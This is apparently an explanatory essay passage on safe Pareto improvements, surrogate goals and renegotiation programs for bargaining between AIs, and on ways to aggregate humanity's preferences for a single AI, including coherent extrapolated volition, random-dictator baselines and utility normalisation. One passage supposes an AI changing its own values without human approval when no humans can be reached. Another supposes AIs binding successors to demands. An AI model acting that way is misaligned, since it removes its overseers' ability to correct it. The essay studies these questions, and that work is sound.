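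Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount, and compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, a form of further training, taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
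- A three-step procedure used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one and respond to the translation.
- A variant of that procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

The separate prompts matter because a model may refuse to give in to a threat it can identify as a surrogate, on the grounds that burning money hurts nobody. In the three-step procedure, the model that responds receives only the translation. This procedure and fine-tuning matched the responses about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects, because it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged when it detects no surrogate threat. All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. The experiments tested only how the target responds, but a surrogate goal protects Bob only if Alice believes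 that his AI has it.

### Renegotiation between programs

Owners who do have forecasts may need a further reason to adopt a safe improvement, because they might worry that it will weaken their bargaining position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study when each side would choose one by its own expectations. Each side submits a program that can read the other's code. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which bargains in the usual way, and a rule for replacing bad outcomes. It works as follows:

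1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out which outcome the two defaults would produce.
3. If both programs propose the same Pareto improvement on that outcome, it carries out its part. Otherwise it lets the default outcome stand.

For example, suppose two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Renegotiation programs could let the assistants settle on slot 3 instead, so each owner gets 1.

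DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side expects to do at least as well by adding renegotiation to the program it would otherwise have used, provided that it is certain the other side won't punish it for doing so. Both sides gain if their programs agree on an improvement. Otherwise, the other side's program responds as it would have to the original program, so nothing is lost by trying.

The programs may still propose different improvements, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each one list a set of outcomes it would accept and adjust the list to the other program. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that is Pareto optimal among those on both lists. They then show that, under similar assumptions, each side weakly prefers a program that guarantees it at least a certain floor, provided that the other side's program does the same. They call the floors for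 the two sides the Pareto meet minimum. For side i it is

fᵢ = the lowest Uᵢ(a) among all Pareto optimal outcomes a

In the meeting example the floor is (1, 1). In the game with 8 points, suppose the Pareto optimal outcomes are all the divisions between (6, 2) and (2, 6). The floor is then (2, 2), because each owner gets 2 by giving way completely. Replacing conflict with (2, 2) raises each owner's expected payoff to 3, compared with 2.5 if (1, 1) replaces it.

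The floor stops at 2 because a higher offer would reward the second AI for insisting. If the first AI accepts (2, 2) in place of conflict, the second gets 2 whether it insists or gives way. But if the first AI accepts (3, 3), the second gets 3 by insisting and only 2 by giving way, so the first owner might lose the chance of getting 6. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee cannot be higher in general, because the two sides can have beliefs under which they get no more than the floor.

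The floor can be low. If one side could take all 8 points in a Pareto optimal deal, and so could the other, the floor would be (0, 0), which would still rule out the conflict at (−8, −8). Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give the example of mutually assured destruction, where the parties avoid annihilation if both would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. The guarantee requires the parties to commit independently of each other, to be certain that each other's commitments are genuine, and to know each other's payoffs.

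The published proof may need repair. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, acknowledges in a 2026 research agenda that the program in the proof offers the floor unconditionally. An opponent therefore has little to lose by bargaining harder. The Center thinks a conditional offer would solve the problem but has not yet confirmed this formally.

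### When the owners bargain for themselves

The owners can tell an AI to treat a harmless outcome as if it cost 8 points, but they can't easily deceive themselves in this way. If they bargain in person and know that conflict has become harmless, they may insist more often. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, therefore require each owner's new payoffs to follow from the old ones by a formula of the form

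new payoff = m × old payoff + c, with m > 0

This preserves the owner's preferences over all gambles, and so gives the owner no reason to bargain differently.

In the game with 8 points, this requirement rules out any improvement even if the owners can pay each other. Since 8 is the highest total they can reach, neither (6, 2) nor (2, 6) can change without making someone worse off. The formula must therefore leave 6 and 2 unchanged, so m is 1, c is 0, and the payoff from conflict stays at −8.

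Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an outside party. The owners bargain with symbolic moves and commit to produce the full 8 points whatever happens. They also commit to payments that leave each owner with the default payoff for the bargaining outcome and give anything left over to the holder of a security. Before they bargain, they sell the security and share the price. In the example, the holder receives 8 − (−16) = 24 points if both owners insist and nothing otherwise. A buyer who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that both will insist would pay up to 12 points. At that price, each owner gains 6 points in every case. Each owner's expected payoff rises from −2 to 4, and the expected total is 8, the planner's maximum.

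In this scheme, the buyer needs a forecast but the owners don't. The owners do need utility they can transfer like money, and enough of it to pay the holder when both insist. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, even without outside buyers, payments between players made safe improvements much more common in randomly generated games. They tested 50,000 games of each size, from three to nine options per player.

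### A terrible default and an unfair one

Safe improvements help most when the baseline is low, because the owners gain more by replacing a worse conflict. If each owner lost 80 points in a conflict instead of 8, replacing it with (1, 1) would raise each expected payoff by 40.5 instead of 4.5. Safe improvements also avoid a problem with some side-effect penalties, which discourage an AI from making large gains over a poor baseline.

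Safe improvements don't correct an unfair division, however. If the AIs would always settle on (6, 2), no safe improvement exists, because the second owner can't gain unless the first loses. This holds whether the first owner has a better claim or just a more stubborn AI. Similarly, Alice is as likely to drive Bob out of the market after he adopts a surrogate goal as before. Two countries might also agree to replace a war over territory with a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both would avoid the fighting, but the country with the stronger army would keep its advantage.

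The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it a strength that these methods preserve bargaining power. Lower demands could make an AI easier to exploit, and higher ones could make conflict more likely. The AIs also don't have to agree on what is fair, as they would under Nash bargaining. These are good reasons to prefer safe improvements when the likely alternative is war. But safe improvements do little for an owner whose AI would have given way every time, because that owner could do better only if the default bargaining changed.

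### Choosing between safe improvements

The owners may favour different replacements for the same conflict. In the game with 8 points, the first would like (6, 2) and the second (2, 6). If neither accepts the other's proposal, they return to the original conflict. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede this difficulty but point out that an owner can benefit without solving it. The owner can instruct the AI to accept whatever safe improvement the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. The first owner would then get 2 instead of −8. In a symmetric game, both sides may see a symmetric replacement as the natural choice.

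However, if the first owner is known to be this accommodating, the second has a strong reason to insist, since insisting would now get them 6 where it used to lead to conflict. The Pareto meet minimum is a more cautious answer, because a side can offer it without rewarding the other for insisting. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make the choice harder, because they let the players redistribute the gains as well as create them.

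### Incentives to demand more

Even if a safe improvement doesn't change the AIs' demands, the owners may choose higher demands in advance because they expect conflict to do less harm. Suppose this raises the probability of conflict in the example from 50 to 90 per cent, and the two agreements remain equally likely otherwise. If (1, 1) replaces conflict, each owner still gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 on average. But if the replacement fails, the average is −6.8, below the original −2.

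The other side may therefore refuse to take part unless it is sure that taking part won't lead to higher demands. The Center discusses two conditions that could reassure it. Under participation independence, an AI makes the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known before setting them that the other side would refuse. An AI that demands 60 per cent of a resource whether or not the other side takes part satisfies participation independence. It still violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that the other side would refuse. The Center hasn't settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

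Selling a security creates a similar incentive. The security is worth more when conflict is more likely, so the owners could raise its price by committing to insist. Sauerberg and Oesterheld rule this out by assuming that the owners make no such commitments before the sale. They also suggest keeping the price hidden until the bargaining is over, so that neither owner can infer anything from it about the other's strategy.

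Another objection, which the Center attributes to Oesterheld, is that a safe improvement can beat the default and still not be the best choice, because one owner might do better with a third strategy. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to answer this by starting from any program a side might want to use, rather than from a particular default. They still assume that the other side won't punish renegotiation.

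### Commitments made too early

An AI can also rule out a safe improvement by committing itself before anyone has considered one. The Center describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. If each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before either discovers the conflict. They could promise to withdraw their demands in that case, but each might fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

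Precautions against other dangers can have the same effect. Developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. This exception would be safe only if the AI could reliably tell a surrogate goal from any other change in its values.

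The order of commitments may matter too. An AI that already has a surrogate goal cares whether the other side carries out a surrogate threat, so it has a reason to avoid reckless demands. But if an AI sets its demands first and leaves the surrogate goal to a successor, it can do so without caring about the threats those demands may provoke.

### Planned evaluations of current models

The Center plans to test whether current AI models make these mistakes. It will check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or fail to suggest a safe improvement when one is clearly advisable. It will also check whether they misunderstand the concept when given a definition, and whether they are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. The Center intends to begin with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that can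 delegate to other agents. It also plans to test simple remedies, such as giving models reading material on safe improvements.

The agenda links to a preliminary example but gives no systematic results. Its authors have the impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though they help with some conceptual tasks. The Center is building a separate benchmark to find out which parts of its research it can delegate to AIs.

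The Center expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how much the behaviour of current models reveals about future ones. It also warns that the remedies could do harm. For example, a model that has learned to avoid early commitments might delay one that would have made a safe improvement possible.

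## One AI for all of humanity

If one AI acted for everyone, there would be no separate AIs to bargain or fight. Its designers would still have to decide what it should do when billions of people want different things, and they could again use Pareto improvements or a weighted sum of utilities. But a group that large is bound to include some people who sincerely want others to suffer. This problem hardly matters when an AI has only two owners or a few auxiliary goals.

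The best-known goal for such an AI is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what they would want if they knew everything the AI knows, could consider every argument and understood themselves perfectly. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page Yudkowsky co-edited, gives the example of bringing lemonade to a friend who asked for orange juice, because they would want it if they knew the refrigerator held only lemonade. The AI would act where most people's extrapolated wishes agree, for instance on not turning everyone into paperclips, but would not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. The page recommends this goal only to people who already know how to align a very advanced AI, and not for their first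 one.

### Three proposals

Extrapolated people may still disagree about important things. For such cases, the Arbital page borrows an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom imagined a parliament where delegates of the theories negotiate and vote. In the version for humanity, every person has a delegate. The baseline for the negotiations is a random dictator, meaning that the delegates bargain as if one of them, drawn at random, would decide. They therefore treat an option with 1 per cent of the votes as having a 1 per cent chance of winning, although an ordinary vote actually decides the outcome.

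This pretence stops a majority from ignoring everyone else. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg (2025) imagines that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would find it mildly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. An AI that follows the majority would do it. If the majority had to allow for a 49 per cent chance that the minority decides, it would drop the idea. The parliament also lets a small group spend its influence on what it cares about most. According to the Arbital page, a few people who strongly oppose cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, since most of the others would gain little from the cruelty.

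The AI researcher David Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, made the second proposal in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). It concerns an AI that carries out limited tasks for a limited time, though these tasks might still transform the world. He argued that the people planning these tasks have an ethical duty to come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", judged both by the citizens' own standards and by an impersonal standard of well-being. He also gave the practical reason that engineers and governments work together better when nobody has to hide their goals. To do this, he proposed collecting specifications from all the parties and looking for the Nash bargaining solution, with the random dictator as the fallback.

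When Cederborg objected to this fallback, davidad clarified that the random dictator could only choose among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The dictator could not choose to hurt heretics, for example, because that would leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI. The clarified proposal therefore uses the world without superintelligence as the baseline for which plans are admissible, and the random dictator as the baseline for how people share the gains.

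### The advantage of wanting serious harm

Cederborg objects in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) that the random dictator gives the most bargaining power to whoever wants to do the most harm. In the paper's example, a few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as it can. If the talks fail, the fanatics' delegates really will vote for the maximum punishment, and all delegates must treat those votes as having some chance of winning. The fanatics would give up this small chance in return for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates will agree if they prefer the lesser punishment to the risk of the maximum one, so they can be brought to accept a worse deal when the AI can think up a worse maximum.

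Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to the Arbital page in 2023. In his example, 1 per cent of people would prefer to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. If Heaven scores 1, nothing scores 0 and Hell scores −100, a random dictator gives everybody else an expected score of

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

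This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up the whole future in exchange for not being harmed. A much smaller group could demand more if the AI were better at causing pain. If the fanatics were one in a million and the AI could devise something a billion times as bad as Heaven is good, the others would have an expected utility of about −999. They would then accept a guaranteed outcome nearly ten times as bad as Yudkowsky's Hell.

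Yudkowsky called this more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, can't be trusted to build an AI with this goal.

The fanatics gain power in the same way as the opponents of animal cruelty, because strong feelings bring influence in this parliament whether they are compassionate or hateful. Cederborg thinks Bostrom could safely ignore hostility because a person torn between moral theories will rarely believe in one that is hostile to another. Among billions of people, such hostility is certain. But if the designers dropped the random dictator and counted votes instead, a 51 per cent majority could again do as it liked.

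### Twenty cakes

In a long exchange with Cederborg, one commenter offered an example that is small enough to calculate. Ten people have one cake each. The AI can make twenty more, and it can also hurt people. Nine of them want cake and don't want to be hurt. The tenth wants cake, resents any that the others get and wants the others hurt. Compared with a world without the AI, their utilities are:

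- each of the nine: own new cakes − harm suffered
- the tenth: own new cakes + harm to the nine − new cakes given to the nine

If the tenth person gets eleven cakes and the others get one each, each of the nine gains 1 and the tenth gains 11 − 9 = 2. This is a Pareto improvement, though the commenter admitted it isn't especially fair.

With equal weights, a cake for one of the nine doesn't change the total utility, because it adds 1 to that person's utility and subtracts 1 from the tenth person's. A unit of harm does the reverse, so it doesn't change the total either. The total is therefore the number of cakes the tenth person gets. An AI that maximises it gives this person all twenty and is indifferent to whether the others get hurt. If the tenth person has even slightly more weight than each of the others, every unit of harm raises the total, and the AI inflicts as much as it can. If the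 tenth person has slightly less weight, the AI hurts nobody but still gives them all twenty cakes. The nine get the cakes only if the tenth person's weight is less than half that of each of the others.

Nash bargaining with an unrestricted random dictator also goes badly for the nine. Suppose the AI can inflict up to 100 units of harm on each of them. Each has a one in ten chance of being the dictator and taking twenty cakes, and the same chance of suffering 100 units of harm under the tenth person, so each expects 2 − 10 = −8. The tenth expects 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (20 + 900) = 74. Twenty cakes are worth only 20 to the tenth person, so cakes alone aren't enough for them to accept an agreement over the 74 they expect without one. The Nash solution gives everyone a gain of 1.8 over these expectations. The tenth person gets all the cakes, and each of the nine suffers 6.2 units of harm. If the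 AI could inflict 200 units on each, each would suffer 16.2.

Under davidad's clarified proposal, the dictator must leave everyone at least as well off as without the AI. If the dictator is one of the nine, they can take ten cakes but must give the other ten to the tenth person to make up for the resentment. If the dictator is the tenth person, they can take all twenty but can't hurt anyone. Each of the nine therefore expects 1 and the tenth expects 2. The commenter's division gives them the same amounts for certain. No other outcome would make them all better off.

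| Rule | Cakes for the tenth | Cakes for each of the nine | Harm to each of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 20 | 0 | any amount |
| Sum with slightly more weight on the tenth | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Nash bargaining, unrestricted dictator | 20 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Nash bargaining, dictator limited to Pareto improvements | 11 | 1 | 0 |

The commenter concluded that Pareto improvements exist as long as the possible gains outweigh people's wish to reduce each other's utility. This condition seemed likely to hold, since fanatics and heretics already trade with each other.

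However, the condition becomes much harder to meet when many people are resentful. Suppose all ten people gain 1 unit of utility from each cake they get and lose k units for each cake anyone else gets. A division meets the condition only if each person gets at least k times as many cakes as everyone else combined. Adding up these ten inequalities shows that the AI can't hand out any cake if k is more than 1/9. If a million people all resented each other, the limit would be about one in a million.

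Real resentment is less general than this. The commenter cited figures showing that over 20 per cent of people say they would take a punch to ensure that someone they dislike receives two. Anyone who means it must want an enemy to receive a punch at least half as much as they want to avoid one. But people can say this without having to take the punch, and they are talking about particular enemies, not everyone.

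### One person's veto

Cederborg thinks limiting the AI to Pareto improvements fails for a different reason. He imagines Bob, who believes that an AI this powerful has a duty to punish heretics. Bob thinks an AI that neglects this duty is unethical, and he would rather have no AI than let an unethical one determine the fate of the world. Unlike the tenth person, he can't be won over with cake. Dave, whom Bob considers a heretic, strongly objects to punishment. Compared with having no AI, sparing Dave makes Bob worse off and punishing Dave makes Dave worse off, so no policy is a Pareto improvement.

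Even doing nothing isn't a Pareto improvement, because an idle AI also spares Dave. The AI can't choose the baseline either, because the baseline is a world in which nobody built it. Cederborg concludes that the set of Pareto improvements is empty for any large group, and that the proposal therefore isn't coherent.

Bob's views combine fairly ordinary moral feelings. Many people believe that some wrongdoers deserve punishment, that someone who neglects a serious duty is a bad person, and that it matters who is in charge. In normal politics such views don't give anyone a veto. Cederborg points out that an economist who calls a reform a Pareto improvement has implicitly left out people who want heretics to burn in hell. An AI that applied the Pareto criterion literally to everyone would have to count them.

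The commenter initially put the chance that objections like Bob's leave no Pareto improvements at 20 per cent, and gave three reasons for thinking it unlikely:

- Bob's beliefs might not survive extrapolation (20 per cent).
- Some improvements might be compatible with his beliefs (50 per cent). For example, the parliament could create an AI that is unable to punish Dave and so has no duty to, or many AIs of human ability that improve the world without determining its fate.
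- A parliament of minds that know everything and have reflected for eternity might find some ingenious solution (80 per cent).

The commenter warned that these figures were unstable and imprecise. If the three possibilities were independent, they would all fail only 8 per cent of the time. The overall figure of 20 per cent makes sense only if they tend to fail together.

Cederborg replied that extrapolation would have to change everyone with values like Bob's, because one remaining pair like Bob and Dave would block every policy. If a thousand such people each had an independent 99 per cent chance of changing their minds, the chance that all of them would is about 1 in 23,000. But an argument that persuades one perfectly informed person might persuade them all, so the chances needn't be independent. Cederborg's stronger point is that Bob holds a basic value rather than a mistaken belief about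 facts, so learning more wouldn't necessarily change it.

He thought the indirect solutions would not satisfy Bob either. To Bob, building a successor that can't punish Dave is no better than refusing to punish him, and releasing many weaker AIs is itself a way of determining the fate of the world. The delegates can't find an ingenious solution because they bargain only over plans that already satisfy the rule, and here none do. The AI has no goal of finding a way around that. If the delegates could bend the rule, the fanatics' delegates could bend it too, and the heretics would lose the protection it was meant to give them.

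The commenter eventually agreed that Bob's argument works against this baseline, and suggested comparing each plan with what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing. Doing nothing would then always pass, and Bob could no longer object to the AI's mere existence. Cederborg answered with a variant of Bob who thinks that something that never acts isn't a person, and so doesn't consider an idle AI unethical. This Bob considers an AI that acts and spares Dave worse than an idle one, so again no change passes.

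The commenter found this second objector much less convincing. Nobody knows how many people would hold such views after extrapolation, but a rule that gives everyone a veto has to satisfy even the most stubborn of them. davidad's original aim was less strict, since a plan can come close to a Pareto improvement even if no plan is one, but the designers would need a way to measure closeness. Cederborg expects that if they relaxed the rule until some plan passed, people like Bob would dominate the result again.

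### When the baseline is bad for everyone

The no-superintelligence baseline may also protect people too little. Cederborg considers a case where the rule covers only Bob and Dave. In this version, Bob regards half of humanity as heretics, and Dave is an altruist who wants people's lives to be as good as possible on average. Bob accepts an AI only if it punishes the heretics, and Dave accepts it only if the average rises. The Pareto improvements are therefore plans that make life much better for half of humanity and worse for the other half.

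How much worse depends on the baseline. Suppose lives score from −100 to 100, everyone has the same score b without the AI, and the AI raises everyone who isn't a heretic to 100. Dave accepts a score of h for the heretics if

(100 + h) / 2 ≥ b

which means that h must be at least 2b − 100. If life without the AI would be fairly good, at 60, the heretics' lives can't fall below 20. If it would be bad for everyone, at 5, they can fall to −90.

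The rule would forbid this if the heretics were in the goal set, because each of them would have a floor of 5. Cederborg's dilemma is that no policy is admissible if the goal set includes everyone, but a smaller set leaves the people outside it unprotected. Even the people in the set are guaranteed only the baseline, which may be very low.

Even a terrible baseline does not guarantee that a Pareto improvement exists. Cederborg imagines a baseline where the AI makes everyone feel as if they are on fire for as long as possible. If nobody wanted others to suffer, almost any change would be a Pareto improvement. But suppose Gregg and Jeff both want heretics to suffer, and every person is a heretic according to at least one of them. Relieving anyone's pain then makes Gregg or Jeff worse off, so the rule forbids it. Two such people would be enough to rule out relief for everyone, though Cederborg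 admits that people this extreme must be rare.

### Rescaling utilities to equal variance

A weighted sum gives nobody a veto, but the designers have to put billions of people's utilities on a common scale. To give everyone an equal say, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively recommend rescaling every utility function so that all have the same variance. The variance is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean, taken over all the options. Their paper is mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they consider the arguments relevant to groups of people too. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that the method gives people an equal say in the sense that, under strong assumptions of ignorance, each person is equally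 likely to change which option comes out best. It also gives an example of a game in which the method does not work.

A simpler method would set everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. MacAskill and his co-authors reject this because it favours theories that sort all options into two classes. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She is 1 per cent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so the method implies that Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer to save her family. Equal variance gives a two-class theory a smaller range than a theory that puts most options near the middle.

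But equal variance has a weakness of its own, which Cederborg illustrates with a different Bob. This one gives the maximum utility to exactly one option and the minimum to all the rest. Suppose there are N equally weighted options, and Bob scores his favourite 1 and the others 0. The variance of his utilities is

(1/N) · (1 − 1/N)

so for large N the standard deviation is about 1/√N. With a million options it is 0.001, and the distance between Bob's best and worst options is 1,000 standard deviations. For someone whose utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is 1/√12, or about 0.29, and the distance is only about 3.5 standard deviations. Once all the standard deviations are equal, Bob outvotes 288 such people, even if his favourite is the worst option for all of them and they agree on the best one.

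MacAskill and his co-authors discuss two other measures of spread: the average distance between two randomly chosen options and the average distance from the median option. Cederborg notes that Bob wins under these as well. His advantage is larger than it is under the variance, because the variance squares each distance and so gives more weight to his one extreme score. The next table shows the distance from best to worst after rescaling, again with a million options.

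| What the method makes equal | Bob's range | Range of a person with evenly spread utilities | Number of such people Bob outvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | none |
| Variance | 1,000 | 3.5 | 288 |
| Average distance between two options | 500,000 | 3 | about 167,000 |
| Average distance from the median | 1,000,000 | 4 | about 250,000 |

An AI would need about 8 × 10²⁰ options for Bob to outvote eight billion people under equal variance. Cederborg thinks it would have more than enough, because it could build an enormous number of different successors or arrange the world in an enormous number of ways. For an ordinary person, many of these options are nearly as good as the best and many are nearly as bad as the worst, while Bob accepts only one.

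Bob's power under an equal say depends on whether his favourite option is available. Over a long series of unrelated choices, like those faced by a person weighing moral theories, it would almost never be available, so he would hardly ever affect the result. On Cederborg's account, the AI makes a single decision, what to build next, that settles everything else, and Bob's favourite is always among the options.

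A mind like Bob's may be very rare, but people could also pretend to have one. Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every method of this general kind can be manipulated by lying, unless it makes one party a dictator. An AI that relied on what people said would not detect a lie, though perfect extrapolation would. Armstrong adds that the result depends on which irrelevant options are on the list. If the designers grouped the million options into a thousand but kept Bob's favourite separate, he would outvote only nine people.

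Some other ways of adding utilities don't depend on the number of options, but each requires a choice of unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that several well-known methods, including Harsanyi's, are sums of comparable utilities that differ only in their implicit unit.

The no-decline rule gives this Bob almost no power. Unless his favourite outcome would have come about without the AI, he starts at his minimum, so no policy can make him worse off and he can't block any. The Bob who insists on punishment can block everything because he considers the world without the AI much better than the one it would create. Someone whom almost no outcome satisfies can therefore control a rescaled sum, while someone who prefers the baseline can make the no-decline rule fail.

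### Leaving hostile preferences out

An obvious way to protect people from fanatics is to ignore the wish to hurt others. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports the weighted sum, thought utilitarians should do this. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he also distinguishes the manifest preferences people show in their behaviour from the true preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the best state of mind for a rational choice. He counts only the true ones, which makes his proposal similar to extrapolation.

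Harsanyi also excludes some preferences from the sum even if they are true in this sense, in particular those arising from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argues that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of malice. Someone with hostile feelings remains a member of the moral community, with only the hostile part of their personality excluded.

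Harsanyi acknowledges that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart took the opposite view. He also mentions Leonard Nelson, who held that people need to respect only each other's legitimate interests but gave no clear test for legitimacy. Harsanyi thinks a good theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward, but leaves it for another occasion.

In the cake example, Harsanyi's exclusion removes two of the three terms in the tenth person's utility, leaving only the wish for cake. With equal weights, every unit of harm now lowers the total, so the AI hurts nobody. The total is also the same however the twenty cakes are shared, even if one person gets them all, so the designers still need a selection rule. They have to exclude both terms. If they excluded only the wish for harm, the resentment would still make the total lower for every cake that went to one of the nine, and the tenth person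 would still get all twenty.

Under the no-decline rule, the exclusion makes any division of the cakes admissible as long as nobody gets hurt. Nash bargaining then gives everyone two cakes from either baseline. The tenth person no longer gains from being resentful.

But judged by the tenth person's own preferences, this outcome scores 2 − 18 = −16, which is much worse than having no AI. It is a Pareto improvement in people's shares of cake but not in how well their preferences are satisfied. davidad hoped to satisfy both standards, people's own preferences and impersonal well-being, but an equal division can't do that here. The exclusion also weakens the usual argument for the Pareto criterion, that nobody has a reason to object, because the tenth person does have a reason and the designers have decided not to count it.

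Cederborg would give that decision to the people whom the preferences are about. In his modified version of the parliament, the AI counts a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of the AI counting it. The nine would presumably not approve of the AI counting the tenth person's resentment or the wish to see them hurt, so the result is the same as under Harsanyi's exclusion. The fanatics could also no longer use the maximum punishment as a threat. Cederborg thinks that giving each individual some such influence is necessary for safety but not sufficient. He concedes that decisions about many borderline cases would be arbitrary. For instance, a fanatic who sincerely believes that punishment will save Steve's soul could claim to be concerned for his well-being.

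The Bob who wants punishment is one of the harder cases because he can say that he objects to an unethical AI determining the fate of the world and does not particularly want to see Dave suffer. When the commenter proposed that nobody should be able to reject a plan merely because it makes someone else happier, Cederborg answered that Bob would still reject an AI that spared Dave. Cederborg's own rule can exclude this objection only if a preference about the AI's character also counts as a preference about Dave.

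Other vetoes involve no hostility towards anyone. One person might prefer no AI to an AI that observes their neighbour's religion, and the neighbour might prefer no AI to one that doesn't. If both preferences count and the baseline is a world without the AI, the rule still permits no policy.

Excluding hostile preferences doesn't solve the problem with equal variance either. The Bob with a single favourite option may just want one exact arrangement of the stars, which isn't a hostile preference. Rescaling can even give a fanatic back some of the power that the exclusion took away. Without the hostile preferences, the fanatic's utilities usually vary less from option to option, so the AI has to multiply them by a larger factor to restore the common variance. This gives the fanatic's ordinary wishes more weight. Designers could avoid this by calculating each person's scale before excluding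 anything, but then the fanatic's ordinary wishes would count for less than other people's.
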